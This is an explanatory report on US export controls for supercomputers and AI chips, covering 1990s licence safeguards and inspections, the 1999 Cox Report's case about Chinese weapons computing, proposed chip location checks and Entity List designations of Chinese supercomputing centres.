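Screening before a sale depends on what the buyer says it will do with the computer. But after delivery, the owner can pass the machine to someone else or run different programs on it. The United States tried to prevent this by attaching conditions to licences and sending officials to inspect exported computers. The November 1997 law required such visits for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a tier 3 country.

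### Conditions attached to a licence

A set of these conditions is called a safeguard plan. By the late 1990s the export regulations listed 36 possible conditions, mainly for sensitive buyers and the largest machines. In tier 3, for example, the government could require extra safeguards at the buyer's site for computers above 10,000 MTOPS.

Licence conditions required the exporter to protect the computer from theft or diversion on the way, and nobody could resell it or transfer it within the country without written permission from the Bureau of Export Administration. They also required daily inspection of the usage logs, keeping records for at least a year, and a quarterly audit of the site by an independent consultant. According to GAO, a licence could also limit who had access to the computer and require the buyer to accept remote electronic monitoring or short-notice inspections of its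 programs.

A usage log is a record of who ran each program, when, and for how long. At a weather centre, the forecasting programs start at fixed hours, so the log should look much the same each day, and an unexplained job that occupied the whole machine for three days would stand out. But the log identifies a program only by its name, which the user chooses, and a computer's administrators can usually edit its logs. The quarterly audit by an outsider partly addressed these weaknesses.

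By 1998 the government was doing very little of the monitoring this demanding system called for. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for making sure the buyer followed the plan. But exporters often hoped to sell the same customer another computer, so they had little reason to look hard for violations.

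Most exported computers had no safeguard plan, because the conditions came with a licence and nearly all exports after the 1996 reform were unlicensed.

### What a visit can establish

In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the buyer's site to confirm that the computer is there. GAO counted 20 such visits by American embassy staff over three calendar years, plus 19 visits to high-performance computers by special teams from Washington during 1997. American companies exported thousands of such computers in that time, although most went to close allies. Britain, Germany and France did not let American officials visit, but had their own officials check the computers and pass on the results.

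A visit can show that a buyer has moved or resold the machine. For example, an official visiting the Chinese institute that bought the Sun server in 1996 would have found no server. A visit would have been much less useful for the computers at Chelyabinsk-70, which were where Silicon Graphics had sent them.

Finding out what a computer runs is much harder. It looks the same whether it is forecasting rain or simulating a warhead. The owner usually knows that a visitor is coming and can delete a program beforehand and reinstall it afterwards. If the program is still there, it may be stored only as machine instructions, which take even an expert a long time to interpret. The calculations may not show what the program is for, because civil programs also calculate how metal deforms and how shock waves travel. A computer that spent 20 hours a day on weather and four on weapons would appear to be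 a weather computer on most visits.

Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was used. They did not think the visiting officials could detect this, partly because those officials had no computer training. Specialists could have learned more by analysing the data on the computer, but GAO described this as costly and intrusive. Even a car company or bank that did no weapons work might refuse to let a foreign government read its files.

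### The June 1998 arrangement with China

China had refused American requests for visits since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty, but the United States had kept approving sales. In June 1998 China agreed to cooperate. The Clinton administration told the Cox Committee that China would object to publication of the terms, but the committee's report described several of China's conditions.

China did not regard American requests for checks as binding, and it would decide whether and when each check took place. One of its own ministries would conduct the check, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation. China would not allow checks more than six months after a computer arrived. A buyer could therefore wait six months and then misuse the machine without risking a check.

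Iain Baird, a deputy assistant secretary at Commerce, described the procedure a little more favourably. He said that China's trade ministry carried out the checks in the presence of the American commercial attaché. The same ministry had at first vouched for the Changsha institute in 1997.

The arrangement also covered few computers. It applied only to exports from 26 June 1998, so it left out everything shipped in the first seven months after the new law. It also excluded computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS that civilian buyers imported without a licence, which were the great majority. By 12 November, officials had completed one check in China and had one more pending, although exporters had given notice of 434 computers for Chinese buyers by the end of September.

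Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, hoped to extend the checks by having exporters obtain end-use certificates from the Chinese government. China had said it was willing to issue them, but the office responsible reportedly had a staff of five, and exporters were giving notice of about 11 computers a week.

The committee thought China's conditions made the arrangement useless, which is a fair judgement of its ability to detect misuse. A government certificate might still have had some diplomatic value. The United States had recovered the Sun server in 1997 without any right to inspect it, and a false certificate would have strengthened the American case if a certified computer had turned up in a weapons laboratory.

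### Devices that would watch or limit the computer

A computer that officials could not watch might instead have safeguards built into it. American developers were working on four kinds of built-in safeguards in 1994 and expected to start testing the underlying technology within two years.

- A modified version of the Unix operating system would run only programs on an approved list. It suited buyers with a fixed set of tasks, such as weather centres, oil companies and banks.
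- A sealed recorder, comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder, would log activity on storage that nobody could overwrite. Manufacturers could build it into ordinary workstations.
- "Meltdown" software would need an update from the manufacturer at fixed times, and the computer would stop running without it.
- Automated auditing tools would search very large logs for the few events that deserved an inspector's attention.

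A 1996 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, added the idea of tagging exported machines. Each tag would find its position by satellite and report it in encrypted form over a wireless network. Similar devices were already monitoring nuclear materials. A more elaborate tag could also report how the machine was used, such as whether a machine tool had made anything that resembled an aircraft part.

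None of these devices became a standard condition of computer exports. According to the Cox Committee, nobody had shown that the four safeguards were cheap, sensitive enough to catch most illegal use, and hard for a determined owner to get around, though the auditing tools looked promising. Experts doubted that they would be widely used soon.

These methods had practical and commercial problems. An owner with complete control of a computer can try to replace its operating system. Somebody has to collect and read a sealed recorder, which requires the kind of access that China refused. Meltdown software would have given a foreign weather service good reason to fear losing its computer in a diplomatic quarrel, and to buy a Japanese one instead. RAND likewise expected buyers to choose untagged products unless every seller of a technology used tags. It also thought tags were practical only for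 physically large equipment, but computers were becoming smaller and more numerous. The rising thresholds probably also weakened the case for further work, because fewer and fewer computers needed a licence that could require such a device.

### Location checks for AI chips

The idea returned when the United States began restricting exports of AI chips in 2022. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because it relies on extrapolating from the cases investigators have found.

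Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers, a simple form of tagging, in some chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted (quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). Trackers can help investigators follow a particular shipment, but smugglers can remove any they find, and the method is unsuitable for keeping count of chips over several years.

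Current proposals would mostly use the chip itself. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The chip also needs a secret key to prove that the reply is its own, because otherwise a different machine in Singapore could answer for it.

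*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes that verifying a chip's location with software alone is feasible and relatively cheap. Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared this approach with the alternatives. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, inventory software and satellite positioning all fell short on security.

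The group then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In every scenario, ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The researchers still wanted inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results, and said the ping-based method had serious limitations.

One limitation of location checks is their precision. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that early demonstrations could place a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell whether a chip is in Hanoi or China, since Hanoi is within 125 miles of the Chinese border. Regulators would have to choose between investigating many legitimate chips near borders and missing some smuggled ones. Tang and Tran's working group of specialists saw the checks as a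 way to decide where to investigate first, for instance when a chip stops responding.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make such mechanisms a condition of export. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the act would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The final text of the defence bill was due in December.

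Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and it could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of ping-based checks. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence first. The visits in the 1990s also had this weakness, and Commerce made none at short notice even where a licence allowed it.

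Chip companies object to the requirement itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents them, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalled that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had said in private that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the company has developed software that can show which country some of its newest chips are in, which makes it hard to argue that even a rough check is impossible.

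A more lasting objection is that buyers may distrust a chip that reports to a foreign government. Nvidia has stressed that its software cannot disable a chip. Tang and Tran warn that each additional layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own chips, which would reduce American influence. Foster plans to go further with a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence to operate before it could connect. This is close to the meltdown software of 1994 and would give foreign buyers the same reason to worry.

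Even a perfect location check would not show how a chip is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check is therefore an automated and much more frequent version of the old verification visit. It could catch a resale like the one to Changsha, but not a buyer who keeps the chips at the approved location and misuses them.

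### Using a computer without importing it

Someone who can log in to a computer over a network can use it without taking delivery, so export officials have no shipment to stop. The Cox Committee raised this problem in 1999 about the American weapons laboratories, where foreign scientists used powerful computers both as visitors and over the internet.

Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign visitor counts as an export to the visitor's country, known as a deemed export. The committee argued that Chinese visitors should therefore have access only to computing power that the United States would let China import. Because the laboratories did not rate their machines in MTOPS, they could not tell which ones exceeded the limits. Foreign nationals used one fairly modest laboratory computer that was well above the licensing threshold, and nobody had obtained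 a licence. Commerce officials could not remember the weapons laboratories ever applying for a deemed export licence.

Access through five universities in the Energy Department's weapons simulation programme further weakened the controls. By the committee's count, hundreds of the universities' research students and staff could use the laboratories' computers, and up to half were foreign nationals. The export rules counted Chinese citizens with permanent residence in the United States as Americans.

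The committee argued that the laboratories had no effective way to audit what Chinese users ran, and so could not rule out weapons calculations. It did not show that any of these users had run one. Its legal argument is also open to question, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code, and a visitor who runs a program on someone else's computer does not necessarily receive either.

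A similar dispute began in January 2026 over ACCESS, a programme that gives academics time on supercomputers. It is run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research. The lead researcher must be based in the United States but can add colleagues abroad. On 15 January John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the NSF that Chinese universities with military ties appeared to hold credentials for the system. *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, says that the news site NextGov/FCW confirmed the findings. The dozens of institutions included the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university already under US export controls.

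The foundation had not replied by 21 January. FDD suggested that the United States might have paid for Chinese nuclear weapons research, but acknowledged that the extent of the access was unclear. The credentials show that someone could have used the computers, but investigators would need the usage records to learn whether anyone did, and for what. These records should be far easier to get than those of a machine in China, because the computers are American.

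For AI, the main route is renting time on restricted chips, which a Chinese company can do through a data centre in another country. In principle, a cloud provider is better placed to police its customers than an exporter was in the 1990s, since it already measures their use for billing and can cut off access at once. But Tang and Tran point out that customers can hide behind intermediaries or divide a large job among many small rentals. If they split a job across ten clusters, a reporting threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch it. Providers would then have to compare the behaviour of many more accounts, most of them belonging to researchers and companies doing nothing wrong.

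In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this kind of access, effective 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. As in 1996, much of the screening therefore falls to companies that earn money from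 the customers they screen.

Foreign customers' remote use of computers inside the United States is harder to regulate under export control law. The government can attach conditions to a chip when it goes abroad, but no hardware leaves the country when a foreign customer logs in to an American data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to cloud computing services and give BIS a clearer basis for requiring licences for such access. The House of Representatives had passed the bill by February 2026, when Tang and Tran wrote that Congress was still considering it.

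## The Cox Report's case about Chinese weapons computing

The Cox Report of 1999 is the best-known official argument that American computers were helping China's nuclear weapons programme. The House of Representatives created the select committee that wrote it in June 1998. The committee had five Republicans and four Democrats, and its chairman was Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped investigate failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets, and the House originally wanted the committee to find out whether their advice had improved China's missiles.

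According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee turned to nuclear secrets after Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, pointed to a problem in that area in mid-October 1998. It heard testimony about nuclear secrets on only two days, in November and December, and approved its report unanimously on 30 December. It issued a classified version on 3 January 1999 and a public one, in three volumes, on 25 May.

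The espionage claims got most of the attention. The House Select Committee's *Cox Report Overview* (1999) said that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and design information for the neutron bomb, which is meant to kill mainly by radiation. The most advanced of the seven was the W-88, a small warhead for submarine-launched missiles. China's long-range missiles still carried large, heavy warheads based on 1950s designs, but the mobile missiles it was developing needed smaller ones. The committee expected the next generation of Chinese warheads to use elements of the stolen designs.

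An important piece of evidence was a secret Chinese document containing W-88 design information, which a Chinese national gave to the CIA in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had been directing this person, but its analysts still believed the American information in the document was real.

### From stolen designs to American computers

The committee gave computers a chapter of their own, *High Performance Computers*. Its argument there and in the overview runs roughly as follows:

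1. China held stolen information about modern American warheads.
2. It had agreed to stop testing. It announced a moratorium in July 1996 and signed the test ban treaty that September.
3. It therefore needed simulation to turn the information into dependable weapons and to keep them dependable.
4. American computers fast enough to help became much easier to buy in January 1996.
5. Nobody could check what Chinese buyers did with them.

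Simulation could help China turn stolen designs into working weapons. A country that steals a design still has to make the weapon from its own materials and fit it to its own missile, so it can't be sure the result will work. The committee expected Chinese designers to run a simulation many times, changing one value at a time, to find out which uncertainties mattered. It thought even computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might be powerful enough to help China exploit the stolen neutron bomb and W-88 designs without further tests.

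The committee also feared that China would steal the American laboratories' simulation programs, known as codes, and the test data behind them. It believed China had only a modest set of codes of its own. In March 1999, after the committee had finished its work, the FBI discovered that a Los Alamos scientist had moved a huge volume of secret weapons codes to an unclassified computer. When the Congressional Research Service wrote in June, it was still not known whether China had gained access to them.

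Such a theft would have made export limits on faster computers less effective. With American test data to make up for slower machines, China's designers could have done more with modest computers that were already hard to control.

The dates also limit how much American computers could have contributed to China's warhead designs. The committee believed that China had used its tests of 1992 to 1996 to develop smaller, lighter warheads. Those tests were over by the end of July 1996, and American companies sent China only 23 unlicensed computers above 2,000 MTOPS in all of that year. Computers that arrived later could help China adapt, certify or maintain the new warheads, but not develop the designs it had already tested. China may since have broken its moratorium on testing. According to Defense Daily, the State Department has accused it of a secret explosive test in 2020.

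The committee blamed American policy for making the computers available. It found that the National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, had once actively reviewed computer exports but had withdrawn from the debate by 1995. The stated reason was concern for the American computer industry. Officials had also relied on an assessment by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The institute had based the assessment on meetings of specialists and had kept none of the documentation from the meetings.

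In the committee's view, American sales mattered because China could not mass-produce such computers at a reasonable cost.

### The export figures

The committee estimated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. The total combines three different kinds of figure.

| Computers above 2,000 MTOPS for China | Number | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a licence, 1996 | 23 | Exports |
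| Without a licence, 1997 | 123 | Exports |
| January to September 1998 | 434 | Notices of intended exports |
| With a licence, 1994 to 1998 | 23 | Computers approved |
| Total | 603 | Possible maximum |

The true number was probably a good deal lower, because many proposed sales did not go ahead. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reported 938 proposed exports to civilian buyers in countries of concern, but only 390 computers exported during fiscal year 1998. The two counts may not cover exactly the same months. If the Chinese notices led to exports at the same rate, about 180 of the 434 computers were shipped, and the total would be about 350.

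The figures for licensed computers are also uncertain, though less so. Some of the approvals may date from 1994 or 1995, although the total is supposed to start from 1996. The committee also said all 23 computers were rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, but then put two of them above 11,000.

Most of the computers were near the bottom of the controlled range. The committee reported that about 77 percent, or 388 machines, were rated below 4,000 MTOPS. But 388 is 77 percent of about 504, so the percentage cannot cover all 603. The prices also suggest fairly modest equipment. The 434 computers in the 1998 notices were worth $96.9 million, an average of about $223,000 each, while a Cray C90 cost about $30 million. Part of the growth since 1996 must also have come from ordinary servers getting faster, because more of them passed the fixed 2,000 MTOPS threshold each year.

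The committee made a clearer mistake in explaining why manufacturers wanted looser rules, evidently counting three years of Chinese computer sales as one. It wrote that Chinese customers bought 9.68 million personal computers and workstations in 1998, and that American exporters could expect a share worth $1.8 billion a year. The chance to win this share apparently drove their lobbying. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the committee put sales at 2.18 million in 1996, 3 million in 1997 and 4.5 million in 1998, which add up to 9.68 million. The yearly market was therefore less than half as large as the committee thought.

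### What the committee judged and what it showed

The House Select Committee stated its main conclusion with varying degrees of confidence. In its overview, it wrote that China "has in fact used HPCs to perform nuclear weapons applications". The summary of the *High Performance Computers* chapter makes a similar judgement without specifying that the computers were American. Later in the chapter, the committee predicted that China was "almost certain to use" American ones, basing this on China's need for simulation.

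In the same chapter, the committee admitted that there was "limited information" on how China used such computers for military purposes. It thought buyers might have diverted American machines to weapons work, since nobody had an effective way to check.

The published evidence supports the narrower claim that Chinese organisations that developed missiles, spacecraft, submarines and military aircraft had obtained American high-performance computers. The committee did not publish an example of one of these machines running a nuclear weapons calculation. The lack of inspections helps explain why such evidence would be hard to find, but it does not show that the calculations took place.

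The committee's list of export violations includes one with a nuclear connection. In December 1996 New World Transtechnology, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computers to a nuclear equipment factory in China in August 1992, and the court fined it $10,000. The committee did not report how fast the computers were or how the factory used them. Apart from the Sun server in Changsha, the other Chinese cases on the list also began before the 1996 reform. These earlier cases show that some exporters broke the older, stricter rules, but they don't show that the looser rules helped China's weapons designers.

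The committee was also inconsistent about how much China needed the machines. The overview said that China "requires" high-performance computers to design advanced weapons from the stolen information, but the committee conceded in the chapter that they were "not necessary to design nuclear warheads". The statements are partly compatible, since a fast computer matters less for designing a warhead than for gaining confidence in it without a test. However, someone who read only the overview would see only the stronger claim.

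A technical afterword to the chapter also weakens the committee's case. In April 1998, Los Alamos spent four days and $150,000 building a cluster called Avalon from 70 ordinary processors. Its rating of 37,905 MTOPS was nearly four times that of the fastest American computers exported to China. Livermore officials thought any country with the money could reach about 50,000 MTOPS this way.

Government and industry specialists at a meeting in October 1997 were less impressed by clusters. They mostly agreed that some security problems would never run well on them, and that a country would need several years to write the software to use a large one fully. If the Livermore officials were right, refusing China a 5,000-MTOPS server would have achieved very little. The committee reported both opinions without deciding which was correct.

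### The intelligence agencies' assessment

At the committee's urging, U.S. intelligence agencies assessed the damage from Chinese espionage, and a panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed their work. The agencies' *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* came out on 21 April 1999, a month before the public Cox Report. They agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and thought this had probably accelerated its work on future weapons.

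They were more cautious about the extent of the damage. According to the Congressional Research Service, they did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints, and they thought it more likely that China had used American information to guide its own programme than to copy American warheads. They could not tell how much espionage had contributed compared with open publications, scientific contacts and China's own research. They had so far seen no resulting improvement in China's deployed nuclear forces.

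The agencies' findings about stolen weapons information also affect the argument about computer exports. A country trying to copy a foreign warhead without testing it would depend heavily on simulation. If China instead used a few American ideas in designs that it then tested, it had its own test data and less need for very fast computers.

### Critics and defenders

Two Democrats on the committee criticised the report they had voted to approve. John Spratt said the members had relied on a few witnesses about nuclear espionage without checking their testimony with experts at the laboratories, and that some statements "will not bear scrutiny". He also argued that the test ban treaty would hinder China much more than the United States. The committee's own reasoning about China's need to test therefore implied that the treaty was valuable to the United States regardless of computer exports.

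The other critic, Norman Dicks, expected experts to challenge some of the "worst-case conclusions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*. One of these was that China could have more than 1,000 thermonuclear warheads on intercontinental missiles by 2015 if it aggressively developed missiles with several warheads each. Ten years after that date, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads of all kinds. The committee had presented its figure as a possibility rather than a firm forecast, and China's arsenal is now growing quickly. These figures don't measure how much computers contributed to the arsenal.

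In December 1999 Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation published a longer critique, *The Cox Committee Report*, edited by Michael May, a former director of Livermore. In it, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found factual errors and many poorly supported conclusions. For example, the committee had written that the United States never deployed a neutron bomb, although the country had deployed three types.

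The critique had no chapter on computers, but it said that the American designers of the W-70, a neutron weapon, and of the W-88 had not needed advanced computers. It also said that stolen codes alone would not be enough for China to field a new design, especially without testing it. Weapons codes are tailored to their users, are incomplete, and contain many measured values that hold only in limited circumstances.

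The comparison with the American designers has limited force, since they could test their warheads. The argument about codes is stronger, and makes it doubtful that China could have turned stolen designs into reliable weapons with modest computers and no further tests. But it does not rule out that simulation helped China maintain warheads it had already tested.

The critics had a stake in the dispute. May had run one of the laboratories that the committee accused of poor security, and another contributor worked there. Their Stanford centre had also produced the 1995 export control study, which the committee faulted for lacking evidence.

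The committee itself presented many of its conclusions as judgements, which makes it hard to accept Cox's defence of the report, quoted by Johnston and colleagues, that "We did not engage in opinion." A better defence is that some of the evidence was secret. The House Select Committee explained that negotiations with the executive branch had removed important examples supporting its conclusions, and that the classified version remained the definitive one. The Stanford critics acknowledged that some of the evidence might be classified. But Spratt and Dicks, who had approved the classified version, still thought parts of the report went too far.

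### The recommendations and what followed

Four of the committee's 38 recommendations dealt specifically with computers. It wanted Congress to pass laws with these aims:

- The Energy Department, consulting the Defense Department, would review what computer exports to China meant for national security.
- The intelligence agencies would assess the threat from these exports every year.
- China would have to accept inspections without notice by Americans whom the US government chose, under a system to be set up by 30 September 1999. If it refused, the United States would lower the speed of the computers it could buy, deny licences or take other measures.
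- The executive branch would encourage other computer-making countries to adopt similar policies.

A yearly threat assessment could have supplied the evidence that both the 1996 decision and the committee's own case lacked. The demand for inspections was less realistic, since China had only just agreed to a much weaker arrangement.

*Technology Transfer to China* (Smith, McLoughlin and Boesman, 1999) describes the response in Washington. The Clinton administration agreed that American officials should be able to visit licensed computers in China and see how buyers used them. But it said it could not obtain unannounced visits in any country, and that visiting every site would be wasteful. On 9 June the House unanimously approved an amendment to the annual defence bill that adopted several of the committee's recommendations. One provision required the Defense Department to report on the security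 implications of computer exports to China.

The committee had also asked Congress to re-enact the Export Administration Act, which had lapsed in 1994, and to restore its heavier penalties. The Senate passed a bill in September 2001, but the Congressional Research Service (2003) expected that Congress would have to revisit the matter.

The president raised the licensing limits in July 1999, although the committee had wanted to pressure China by threatening to lower them. GAO found that his report to Congress left out the required assessment of the effect on national security.

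The trade with China also continued to grow. GAO found that the United States approved 4,092 high-performance computers for export to China, Russia and other sensitive countries from November 1997 through August 1999. China accounted for 1,924 of them, more than four times the committee's nine-month count, over a period less than three times as long. Some of the approved computers may never have been shipped. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence.

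## Blocking named Chinese supercomputing centres from 2015

By 2015 a performance threshold was of little use against China's fastest supercomputer. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, had led the world ranking since 2013, and its builders had used off-the-shelf Intel processors. The United States instead put the institutions behind the machine on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. The department had named only two institutions on the list before June 1997.

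### How a listing works

Unlike a threshold, which applies to a product, a listing applies to a buyer and can cover nearly everything that buyer might want from the United States. The 2015 listings, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, required a licence for every item under the US export regulations, even an ordinary desktop computer or a replacement memory board. The requirement applied whether the listed institution was the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user, and none of the usual exemptions were available.

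A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted, or might act, against US security or foreign policy interests. It adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list.

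The committee gives no warning before listing an organisation because, the bureau explained, the organisation could use the time to stock up or set itself up under other names. It can ask for removal afterwards, but by then its suppliers may have stopped selling to it. The February 2015 rule also removed a German entry, Satco GmbH of Bremen, which the bureau had listed in December 2013 as part of a smuggling ring. No company of that name legally existed in Bremen, and the listing had been harming an unrelated firm with the same name for over a year.

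### The Tianhe computers

The restrictions on Tianhe-2 began before the listing. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese computer maker that had helped build the machine. Intel spokesman Chuck Mulloy said the company did not believe it needed a licence but stopped shipments immediately and applied for one, according to Xinhua's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015). An early version of the Wall Street Journal's report, *US agencies block technology exports* (2015), dates the refusal of the licence to late autumn 2014.

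On 18 February 2015 the bureau listed the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, though few people noticed until April. The bureau said the university had used American processors and circuit boards to produce Tianhe-2 and an older machine, Tianhe-1A, and that both "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

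News reports made the licence policy sound stricter than it was. Clark (2015), in *U.S. Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*, quoted a statement in the notice that such licences are usually refused, but that statement described the Entity List in general. The bureau promised case-by-case review for the four Chinese institutions. It set a presumption of denial only for the seven other names in the rule, which it linked to the Haqqani Network, an Afghan militant group. Still, Intel's experience a few months earlier gave suppliers little reason to expect approval.

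The bureau published almost no evidence of nuclear work and did not identify a program, a user or a date. US regulations define nuclear explosive activities to include maintaining weapons as well as designing them, so readers could not tell which of these China was supposed to be doing. The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) reports that the committee did not answer when journalists asked why it had chosen these four. The bureau said it used classified information when deciding on removals, and it presumably did the same for additions. The belief may have been well founded, but outsiders could not check it.

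*China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023) reports that researchers at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing wrote in 2017 about the importance of Intel chips to Tianhe-2 and to nuclear reactor analysis. The institute is an affiliate of China's main nuclear weapons laboratory and reportedly does calculations for warhead design. This is circumstantial evidence that weapons scientists took an interest in Tianhe-2, but the work they described was on reactors.

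Tianhe-2's designers said it was mostly for scientific projects such as genome research. The Guangzhou centre had no immediate comment on the listing. Chinese critics had complained in 2014 that the machine was hard to use. Scientific Computing World reports that electricity cost about 600,000 yuan a day, nearly $100,000, and that clients had to write their own programs because so little software was available. The shortage of software would have deterred a weapons laboratory less, since it writes its own simulation programs anyway. The designers' account and the American one can both be true, because a machine used mostly for scientific research could also be used for some weapons work.

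The refusal and the listing immediately affected an upgrade to Tianhe-2. The machine had a peak speed of about 54 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops), and its operators planned to reach 110 petaflops during 2015 with more Intel parts, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015). China kept the chips it already had, and the existing machine had roughly 54,000 times the speed that the Cox Committee had associated with full three-dimensional weapons modelling.

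Doubling the speed would also have improved a single simulation only modestly. Halving the width of the cells takes about sixteen times as much work, so a computer twice as fast can use cells only about 16 percent narrower in the same running time. It could instead run twice as many simulations, which would help designers who want to vary one value at a time. The refusal may have denied China these improvements for a while, but China could already run detailed simulations.

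American specialists mostly worried about the commercial effects. Jack Dongarra, an editor of the TOP500 ranking, and Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory both expected the ban to speed up China's development of its own processors. Michael Hayden wrote that month that he had argued against strict MTOPS limits when he ran the National Security Agency. He had come to think that a healthy American computer industry was worth more to the agency than a lead in speed over any particular country.

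### From nuclear work to military modernisation

The table shows how the bureau's stated reasons changed in later rounds. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse a licence unless the exporter gives them a good reason to grant it. They are even less likely to grant one under a policy of denial.

| Date | Main supercomputing organisations added | Stated reason | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
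| February 2015 | Defence university; centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Nuclear explosive activities | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon, Wuxi Jiangnan institute, Higon and two related chip companies | Military users and military modernisation, or ties to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
| April 2021 | Centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip organisations | Military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |
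| March 2025 | Six Inspur subsidiaries; four companies linked to exascale computers | Supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial |

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the committee described Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and the defence university as the leaders of China's programme to build exascale computers, which can do at least a billion billion operations a second. Sugon, a computer manufacturer, had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a research institute of the Chinese army's general staff owned the Wuxi institute. These details were more specific than anything the bureau had published about Tianhe-2, but they concerned military work in general.

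The bureau listed the other three companies because of who owned them. Sugon had a majority stake in Higon, which had stakes in the other two, one that designed server processors and one that helped produce chips. The committee accused all three of posing a significant risk, but did not accuse any of them of military work.

According to the 2019 rule, the defence university had got round its own listing since 2015 by buying goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list. *Guofang keji* is Chinese for "national defence science and technology", and Hunan is the university's home province, but an exporter that checked only its customers' English names and addresses against the list might have found no match. The bureau added the alias, which its rule spelled in two different ways, and the four addresses to the list. It also changed the university's licence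 policy to a presumption of denial.

The bureau later said it had listed the university in 2015 for nuclear explosive simulation "and military simulation activities", but the original notice mentioned only nuclear explosive simulation.

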